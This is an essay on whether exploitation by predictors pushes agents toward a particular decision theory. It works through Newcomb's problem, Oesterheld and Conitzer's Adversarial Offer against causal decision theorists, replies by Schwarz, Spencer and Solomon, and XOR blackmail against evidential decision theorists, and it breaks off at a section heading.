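# Does exploitation by other agents push decision-makers toward a particular decision theory?

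## What it means for a decision rule to be exploited

In decision theory, one agent exploits another when it profits by setting up a situation in which the other's decision rule leads it to lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two closed boxes for a dollar each, having put three dollars in every box she expects her customer not to buy. She predicts well enough that buying a box loses money on average, but a customer who follows causal decision theory, probably the most popular decision theory, still buys one.

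A customer like this might eventually start choosing differently, or run out of money and leave the market to people who do. The question here is whether that happens, and whether the pressure favours one decision theory in particular. It applies to people, who are all somewhat predictable, and especially to computer programs, since anyone with a deterministic program's source code can work out in advance what it will do.

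A decision theory is a rule for choosing an option given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Under the main theories, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. This difference rarely affects everyday choices, but it does when someone else is predicting what the agent will do.

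### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

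| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities. The agent supposes that she has chosen an act A and asks how likely each state of the world S is in that light. With U for the value of an outcome, she maximises

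EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the EDT agent takes one box ("one-boxes"), and she would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

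Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In David Lewis's formulation, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, K ranges over the ways in which the things the agent cares about might depend causally on her present act:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

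In CDT, the agent's probability p that the opaque box is full is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. A predictor who can follow that reasoning leaves the opaque box empty, and the CDT agent typically gets $1,000.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a copy of the agent can play the role that the predictor plays in Newcomb's problem. Two agents sit in separate rooms, each knowing that the other reasons exactly as she does, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979)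 compared defecting to taking a transparent box with $1,000 in it, and cooperating to causing a million dollars to arrive in the partner's opaque box. On his view, the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, though some philosophers have disputed that the match is exact.

The CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work through this case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with smaller payoffs. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. If the twin cooperates with a fixed probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too. The twin doesn't have to be a perfect copy. If the twin matches her choice 90% of the time, the EDT agent's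 expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

Functional decision theory (FDT), one of a family also called logical decision theory, leads to one-boxing and cooperation for a different reason. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure, and chooses as if she were determining that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither causes the other's answer. The twin runs the agent's procedure, and a good predictor has an accurate model of it.

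Unlike EDT, FDT gives no weight to mere correlation. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. On the simplest reading of EDT, the agent gives up smoking because lighting a cigarette would be bad news about her health. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion isn't a forecast of anyone's reasoning, and its presence doesn't depend on what their decision procedures output. Formally, a CDT agent evaluates an option by altering the variable for her physical act and tracing the effects, while an FDT agent alters the variable for her procedure's output. FDT's weakness is that someone has to specify what depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for working this out, and called it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

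Updateless decision theory (UDT), which preceded FDT, began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every situation an agent might meet. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she received her present information. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game to show how she differs from an agent who updates on that information. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

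If Alice's card is low and she shows it, she loses nothing, so an agent who takes the card as given shows it. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever it is, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability that it is high stays at one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. The updateless Alice therefore keeps her low card hidden and loses 25 cents that she could have saved by showing it. FDT and UDT overlap heavily, and the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also chooses among policies.

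### Theory, disposition and commitment

Predictors, business partners and thieves respond to what an agent is going to do, and her reasons matter to them only because they help predict it. An agent's disposition is what she would do in a given kind of situation, whatever theory or habit leads her to do it. Very different theories can produce the same disposition.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay because she has nothing to gain by it. An EDT agent would not pay either, because she already knows that she is safe and paying would only tell her that she is $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so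 she gets the ride. So does a person who keeps her promises but has never heard of decision theory, and so does a CDT agent who has found a way to bind herself beforehand.

That last agent has made a commitment, meaning a step taken now that fixes her later behaviour, whether or not others can see it. CDT recommends some commitments if they can be made early enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined the agent, CDT recommends committing to one box, and even paying to do so, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill that box. After the examination, CDT recommends taking both. EDT's recommendation changes in the same way in the version where both boxes are transparent, but the change comes when the agent sees what is inside.

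Some causal decision theorists can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while maintaining that the act of one-boxing is irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the behaviour that FDT and UDT are known for, but explains it as cooperation with one's past self, which requires no new decision theory. A population of one-boxers might include followers of EDT and FDT, CDT agents who committed themselves beforehand, and people who just happen to have the habit. Evidence that some pressure produces one-boxing therefore doesn't show which decision theory it produces, if any.

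### Grades of losing

"Losing" covers several things in this literature, and they are not equally damning.

In the mildest sense, an agent is exploited when it earns less than another agent would have earned. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer leaves with $1,000 and a one-boxer leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares think this settles the case for one-boxing, since the agent only had to be predictably willing to leave $1,000 behind. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that one-boxers get rich in a version with transparent boxes, but considers them irrational because each of them passes up a sure extra $1,000. Such comparisons also shouldn't be given too much weight because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, for any theory one can invent a problem that pays people simply for following some other theory.

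Accepting a loss in expectation is a different matter. When the box seller is right three times in four, her customer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase, which he could have avoided by not buying. Accepting a certain loss is more serious still. In an extended version of the scheme, the CDT customer pays 20 cents, with no chance of getting anything back, to stop the seller from making her offer the next day. Philosophers call a set of offers a Dutch book when each is acceptable to the agent and together they guarantee a loss. Causal theorists can defend accepting an expected loss, because the two camps disagree about what "expectation" means, and by the CDT customer's own figures the box looks like a bargain when he buys it. They can't defend a certain loss this way, which is why Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a Dutch book.

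Only the expected loss and the certain loss involve an agent voluntarily giving up money that she could have kept. The two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty gains $1,000, and no option available to him would have given him more. Had he taken only the opaque box, he would have left with nothing, because the million was available only if the predictor had filled the box. He can foresee all this, and would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to take part. The box buyer, by contrast, had a better option, since she could have walked away and lost nothing.

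The distinction also affects how often such situations are likely to arise. Newcomb's predictor gives money away, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that, so a causal decision theorist can reasonably say that he will never meet one. But if his rule makes him hand over money voluntarily, anyone able to predict him has a reason to seek him out. Blackmail is hard to classify this way, because a victim who has already received the threat may have no way left to avoid a loss, even though the blackmailer chose her because she was willing to pay.

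### How losses could correct a rule

One route is reflection, in which the agent notices that her rule leaves her worse off and changes it. CDT and EDT agents both have reason to do this, since each can foresee situations where she will make a choice she would now like to prevent. This is called dynamic inconsistency, and according to the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* it gives an AI system an incentive to modify itself, which is risky in its own right. However, the agent judges any change by the standards she already has. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would drop CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Similarly, in Soares and Fallenstein's copied prisoner example, a CDT programmer who can alter one program after the copying but before the play makes it defect, because the edit can no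 longer affect the other copy.

Correction can also happen without anyone changing her mind. If agents who earn more leave more copies of themselves, or stay in business longer, their rule spreads and displaces the others. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, models this kind of displacement, with FDT competing directly against other theories. Because displacement depends on relative earnings, even the mildest grade of losing can matter. A two-boxer who has never lost money may still disappear if one-boxers multiply faster. Whether they do depends on how often the environment contains predictors and on whether earning more leads to more copies.

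The remaining route is training, which reinforces whatever earned a high reward, so that the system does it more often. The system needn't understand why it lost, or even represent that it lost. What it learns depends on which comparisons its experience contains, and Demski and Garrabrant give a case where these mislead it. Their learner occasionally takes a random action to see what happens, a standard technique they call epsilon-exploration. It is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft may bring a reward, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. A settled disposition to steal would show up in the code, and the learner would not get the job. The random trials therefore measure the reward for stealing unexpectedly, which is the wrong quantity for an agent whose ordinary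 conduct others can predict.

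## How a predictor can take money from a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their box-selling scheme Adversarial Offer. The buyer may purchase one of the $1 boxes, B1 or B2, or walk away, and if the seller expected him to walk away, she put $3 in both. Both parties believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his expected winnings, and he has no coin or other source of randomness that the seller can't predict. His net gain or loss looks like this:

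| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The seller receives $1 whenever the buyer buys a box. That box contains $3 only if she predicted his choice wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time, so she pays out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and keeps $0.25. An EDT buyer does the same calculation, expects to lose $0.25 on either box, and buys neither.

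The CDT buyer can't use that sum. The figure of 0.25 is the probability that a box is full given that he buys it, and CDT tells him to use the probability he had before taking his own choice into account. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 or neither. These add up to 1. B1 is full unless she predicted B1, so its probability of being full is p0 + p2, and for B2 it is p0 + p1. Together that makes

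P(B1 full) + P(B2 full) = 2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0

Two numbers that add up to 1 or more can't both be below one half. So whatever the buyer believes about the seller, he must think that at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding the money, and by his reckoning that box is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

more than nothing. He buys it.

He knows in advance that he will regret the purchase. Once he has paid, he will treat his choice as evidence about what the box contains, give the box a 25% chance of being full, and value it at 75 cents. Experience doesn't help him, because the derivation doesn't use his record. Even after a hundred purchases, most of them of empty boxes, his probabilities that each of the next two boxes is full still add up to at least 1.

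### How good the predictions have to be

The seller only needs to predict the buyer slightly better than chance. This weakens what would otherwise be the best defence for a causal decision theorist, that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough to set this up. Since he always buys one of the two boxes, she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability q and puts x dollars in the box she expects him to leave. She makes a profit on average if (1 − q) × x is less than $1, and the buyer is certain to want a box if x/2 is more than $1. Any amount between $2 and 1/(1 − q) dollars meets both conditions, and such an amount exists whenever q is above one half.

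At 55% accuracy, the range is $2 to about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, the buyer thinks at least one of the boxes is worth 5 cents more than its price. She pays out 94.5 cents per sale on average and keeps 5.5 cents. The buyer would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe from every version of the scheme.

Most people are predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, where each player also wants to make a move that the other didn't foresee, yet most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program predicts people's moves from their past moves and data from other players. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Against unpredictable opponents, its wins and losses would have been about even. This is decent evidence that people are predictable even when it hurts them, though visitors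 to a website may play more carelessly than someone who is losing money. The program also has a run of earlier moves to work from, which a seller with a new customer would lack.

A causal decision theorist might answer that a program whose source code the seller has read isn't really following CDT, because following CDT includes being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this answer unsatisfactory. It does seem to have a serious drawback, since whether a program follows CDT would then depend on who has seen its code.

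*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a preprint on Newcomb's problem, raises the possibility that Adversarial Offer and other supposed counterexamples to CDT are unrealizable, but leaves this for others to investigate.

Alternatively, the causal decision theorist could grant that the offer is possible but deny that it matters, because nobody designed CDT for such cases. This reply is hard to argue against. But Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's superiority, so it would be odd to count Newcomb's problem in CDT's favor and ignore Adversarial Offer. People who build predictable agents would also still need a decision theory that works well for those agents.

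### Making the loss certain

The buyer can still say that he expected to win, so the seller needs a version in which he is sure to lose.

If the seller offered to take a box back for a small fee after the sale, the buyer would accept because he would regret buying it. But a buyer who foresees that he will return the box has no reason to buy it, so Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that he can pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

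On Monday, the CDT buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as he would any other future event. He knows he will buy a box, and he thinks whichever box he buys will have a 25% chance of being full. So he expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, and he pays 20 cents to avoid it. He would pay any fee below 25 cents. He is now certain to have lost 20 cents, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

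The problem seems to be what the buyer would do on Tuesday, because someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The seller doesn't need inside information, which would disqualify the scheme as a Dutch book in the usual sense. An outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed, so that the seller knew no more about their contents than the buyer.

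Causal decision theorists have an answer to losses that build up over several choices. In the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her future acts like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. On this view, one person's separate choices can likewise add up to a bad result without any of them being a mistake.

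Some critics of CDT, including Spencer, don't think that being exploitable over time is enough to refute it. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* discusses a case in which an agent chooses between one box and two, then bets on whether a predictor foresaw that choice. A CDT agent may well make a pair of choices that guarantees a loss of $15, when another pair would have guaranteed a gain of $25. Spencer treats this as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves, finds that it can have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and concludes that both choices are rational.

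His own objection bears directly on the opt-out fee. An agent may enter Room 1 and collect $35, or enter Room 2 and choose between an envelope containing $40 and two opaque boxes containing $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put the $100 in box B if he expected her to take A, and in A if he expected her to take B. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. In Room 2, the values that CDT assigns to the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and beats the envelope. An agent who follows CDT knows that she would take a box and almost certainly find it empty, so she takes the $35 in Room 1, although she could have taken $40 in Room 2.

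Spencer thinks that a rational agent would never prefer a room where every option pays $35 to a room where she knows that one option pays $40. Someone who prefers the $35 room is protecting herself from her own later choice, which a rational agent never has to do. The prisoner's dilemma defence doesn't help because her two selves don't disagree. If they judge whole plans and both boxes are equally likely to hold the money, the self at the door and the self in Room 2 both value taking a box at $50 and rank $35 last.

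The same test applies to the opt-out fee. If the buyer thinks B1 and B2 are equally likely to be full and is certain that one of them is empty, then under CDT the plan to buy either box is worth $0.50, the plan to refuse both offers is worth $0, and the plan to pay the fee is worth −$0.20. He pays the fee even though he would rank that plan last on both Monday and Tuesday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that no identifiable event between Monday and Tuesday explains the change in CDT's advice. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, CDT's advice changes because the predictor has examined the agent, and in the transparent version, EDT's advice changes because the agent has seen what is in the boxes.

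### Randomising, or refusing to settle

If the buyer let a coin that the seller couldn't predict pick his box, he would get a full one at least half the time and make 50 cents or more on average. But CDT doesn't require him to do this. By his own estimates, tossing the coin is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better box alone. He is willing to toss only when he is indifferent between the boxes, and then he is just as willing to take B1 without tossing. A seller might prevent even that indifference by always leaving an extra cent in B1.

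Some CDT agents might toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. The seller could respond by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but this isn't enough, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty won't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest fix is to have her watch him and remove the money if she sees him toss. Tossing the coin then *causes* the boxes to be empty, which CDT takes into account. Choosing at random is now worth about −$1 times the probability of buying, so he doesn't randomize and is back in the original problem.

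The buyer can leave without losing anything, but he chooses to buy. This weakens the possible objection that this seller punishes him for how he decides, when only what he buys should matter.

A more principled approach is to restrict CDT to ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent believes she will do it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes this test, since it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the agent believes. No option passes in Adversarial Offer. If the buyer is convinced he will take B1, he thinks the money is probably in B2. If he is convinced he will take neither, he thinks both boxes are probably full and wants one.

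If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, using it to make a fifty-fifty choice between the boxes is ratifiable and makes money. But suppose again that the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that he will toss the coin. If he expects to toss it, he would rather walk away, but if he expects to walk away, he would rather buy a box, so again he has no ratifiable option.

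Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies to Oesterheld and Conitzer more directly, by denying that CDT recommends buying a box. In the version of CDT he prefers, an agent must judge her options by her beliefs at the time of choice, including what she has learned from her own deliberation. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes how such deliberation can work. The agent finds the option that currently looks best and becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose it. She adjusts her beliefs about the prediction to match, then repeats the process until her beliefs stop changing. A buyer who does this will start to favour the other box as soon as he leans towards B1 or B2, so he can't make up his mind.

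Schwarz thinks the CDT buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average, while the EDT buyer makes nothing, and he has no reason to pay the opt-out fee. If she can foresee it, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz says that not buying is still intuitively better, but he also finds it understandable to hold that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option here. Paying the 20-cent fee would then make sense for someone who knew he was inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

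This is probably the best reply available to someone who wants to keep CDT's way of calculating, but I don't think it protects the buyers who are most at risk. The part of the reply in which the buyer profits requires indecision that ends unpredictably, which amounts to flipping the coin again. A seller with a program's source code can run the program through its indecision and see which box it takes. For that buyer, Schwarz has only the intuition that leaving is better, and CDT's calculation doesn't give that result.

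### Choosing whole plans, or choosing cautiously

The certain loss arises because the buyer's Monday self can't control his Tuesday self. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider "policy-CDT", under which an agent follows the plan that CDT would have committed to before the first decision. With the opt-out fee, the buyer has four plans: pay the fee, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything beats paying the fee whatever the seller predicted, so he never pays it. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so his choice of plan on Monday can't influence it. Policy-CDT still has him buy a box on Tuesday, and he still loses 25 cents on average.

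Policy-CDT also leaves unclear where a plan should start. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Policy-CDT tells her to one-box, because she made her first decision before the scan, when committing to one box would still have influenced the predictor. Without the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and policy-CDT would tell her to two-box. Few causal decision theorists will want their advice to depend on whether she had an earlier, unrelated decision to make. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes the Monday decision for him. Under ordinary CDT she pays the fee, but it isn't obvious what policy-CDT would have her do.

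Imprecise probabilities work better. It may be unrealistic to expect the buyer to have one exact probability for each box. Suppose instead that he uses several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. If the lowest probability that each box is full is 25%, buying either one is worth −$0.25 to him, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more on every set of probabilities.

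To do this, he has to give up a principle that many people find attractive. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two roughly opposite bets, and the boxes are such bets from his point of view, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Seamus Bradley has argued that people with imprecise probabilities should reject this principle. The protection also depends on how pessimistic he is. If the lowest chance he considers that either box is full is 40%, then each box is worth at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 to him, and he buys.

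Solomon proposes another kind of caution in response to Spencer's envelope. He borrows a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak in which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, good outcomes count for less than under ordinary CDT. An agent who thinks it 50% likely that the predictor foresaw the envelope, and 25% likely for each box, then values either box at $31.25 and takes the $40 envelope. Solomon thinks the case is no special problem for CDT, because causal decision theorists can either accept this kind of risk aversion or explain the envelope's appeal as the same irrational caution that shows up in other puzzles.

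Risk aversion only partly protects a buyer from the box seller. With the same squaring function, a buyer who gives each box a 50% chance of containing the $3 values each at −$1 + $3 × 0.25 = −$0.25 and buys neither. But a more accurate seller can afford a bigger prize. If she is right 90% of the time and uses $5 instead of $3, the buyer values at least one box at −$1 + $5 × 0.25 = $0.25 or more, so he buys one. She then pays out 50 cents on average and keeps the other 50 cents of his $1. With this function, she can exploit him whenever she is more than 75% accurate.

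### Other ways to exploit the same gap

All these schemes depend on the gap between what a CDT agent expects from an act while choosing it and what she expects once she knows she has chosen it. A good predictor makes the gap easy to see, but other philosophers have found ways to exploit it in different setups.

Arif Ahmed's version, which he sets out in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, needs no predictor at all. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one of them:

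| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free to choose between two bets. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would now take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. But she can't affect the distant past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose.

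Causal decision theorists have put more work into answering this than into answering the box seller. In 2021, Sandgren and Williamson proposed a modified "Selective" CDT, meant to handle Ahmed's cases and still two-box in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it always two-boxes. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related dilemma from Adam Elga, partly by treating the laws of nature as predictors. The debate over Ahmed's bet continues, but much of it is about what it means to be free in a deterministic world, and the box seller's scheme doesn't depend on that question.

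Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a way to exploit the gap by trading with the agent both while she is deciding and afterwards. She must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has almost certainly predicted which one and will be waiting there. While she is evenly torn, a CDT agent gives herself a 50% chance of survival, so she will pay 1 unit of utility for a side bet that returns 3 if she lives, which she values at 1.5. Once she has chosen, she thinks she will almost certainly die, so she accepts half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if she lives. The two promises cancel out, and she loses half a unit whether or not she survives. Demski notes that the argument applies only to acts the agent has some probability of choosing, and that the amount at stake shrinks as that probability does. One commenter suggested that a CDT agent might escape by never finishing her deliberation,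 which is a less appealing version of Schwarz's indecision.

Schwarz finds Dmitri Gallow's example more troubling than the box seller. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a cycle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with, and has left that box empty, put $100 in the one after it, and put a $100 debt in the one before it. If the agent expects to keep her box, the next one looks $100 better. If she expects to swap, she thinks her present box holds the debt and the next one is empty, so the next one again looks $100 better. CDT therefore tells her to swap, whichever box she took first. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up with an empty box and has lost $60, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

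Schwarz can't blame this on a foolish first choice, because the three boxes are identical. He replies that the game is rigged in favour of EDT agents, since the predictor gives them an empty first box and gives CDT agents one containing a debt. Two-boxers say much the same about Newcomb's problem, and people who found that reply unconvincing there are unlikely to accept it here.

CDT agents can also be exploited in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" say one half. Christopher Hitchcock gave a Dutch book against CDT agents who are halfers, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) later gave one against those who are thirders.

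### Why someone would make the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. I think that is fair for the orthodox version, in which the buyer has a single set of probabilities, is not averse to risk and does not require his choice to be stable. It is less clear how he should make decisions instead. To avoid the loss, he only has to stop buying boxes. He could do that by following EDT or FDT, by following CDT with suitably pessimistic imprecise probabilities, or by adopting a rule against trading with agents who can predict his choices.

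The customer can decline the seller's boxes without becoming a one-boxer. The usual argument for two-boxing is that an agent should never choose an act when another would do better however things already stand. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject this principle because they think it has counterexamples, and defend two-boxing with a different argument about rational choice and actual value. A customer who agreed with them could turn down the seller and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, getting only $1,000.

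EDT buyers can also lose money to the seller if they underestimate how predictable they are. A buyer who believes the seller is right only 60% of the time expects to gain 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 from a box, so he buys it. But each empty box gives him a reason to raise that estimate, and he stops buying once he thinks she is right more than two thirds of the time. An orthodox CDT buyer can keep buying even after raising his estimate to 75%.

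The box seller profits from a CDT buyer, whereas Newcomb's predictor only gives money away. With a $3 prize, she makes on average 25 cents per sale if her predictions are 75% accurate and 70 cents if they are 90% accurate. She profits whether she herself follows CDT or EDT. If there were many orthodox CDT agents with money to spend, and she could predict them even slightly better than chance, she would have a reason to look for them.

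## How evidential and updateless agents can be made to pay

An EDT agent turns down the box seller, but she will send money to a stranger who writes her the right letter. Suppose her house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The stranger predicts people well and has a reputation for honesty. He finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. His letter explains all this and asks for the money.

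Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of scheme Evidential Blackmail. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), call it XOR Blackmail, because logicians use "XOR" for "one or the other but not both". If the stranger predicts perfectly, an owner's losses depend on what she would do with the letter:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
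| Owner who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Both owners have termites equally often. The payer loses an extra $990 on average, and the stranger gets it.

The EDT agent can see this, but she still pays once she has the letter. Given the letter, exactly one of the two statements is true. If she pays, the house must be sound and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, the house must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying won't remove any termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites.

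The loss can be much larger. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an AI system that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code asks for $100 million under the same rule. On average, a system that pays loses $100.2 million and one that refuses loses $600,000.

The stranger does not have to predict perfectly. If he is right 52% of the time, whether or not the house has termites, an owner who receives the letter has a 0.92% chance of termites given that she pays and a 1.08% chance given that she refuses. With $1,000,000 at stake, that difference is worth about $1,590 to an EDT agent, so she still pays the $1,000.

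### What evidentialists can reply

An evidentialist can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same argument in Newcomb's problem, where they end up richer than two-boxers. But comparing recipients makes paying look much better than it is, because the stranger wrote to payers only when their houses were sound.

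A better reply is that EDT's advice changes for a good reason. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would pay up to $990 for a way to commit herself to refusing. Her willingness to pay the sender is evidence about termites only once she has the letter. Oesterheld and Conitzer list the case among EDT's dynamic inconsistencies, and accept this kind of defence for at least some of them.

That defence explains the change of mind, but the stranger can still make his income certain. Suppose that before he inspects the house, he offers never to write if she pays him $500 now. If she can't bind herself to ignore the letter, she expects to pay an average of $990 later, so she accepts. She is then certain to lose $500, on top of any termite damage, although she could have ignored both the offer and the letter. This closely resembles the opt-out fee that CDT buyers pay, except that here the letter's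 arrival explains the change of mind.

Other evidentialists have tried to repair EDT. On the "tickle defence", an agent who feels an urge to smoke has already learned what she can from it about the lesion, so lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence that she has it. The "ratification defence" limits EDT to ratifiable acts, as some philosophers do with CDT. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that neither defence helps when the correlation is perfect. The stranger has foreseen the owner's final act, whatever urges preceded it, so even perfect self-knowledge doesn't break the link between refusing to pay and having termites. The defences may still help against a stranger who predicts well but not perfectly.

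Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the stranger has done nothing to the house and threatens nothing. On any causal account, the owner could have thrown the letter away without harm. A committed evidentialist will deny that this option was harmless, because owners who throw the letter away turn out to have termites. But she has to admit that the day before the letter came, she would have wanted to be someone who throws it away.

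### A Dutch book that needs no predictor

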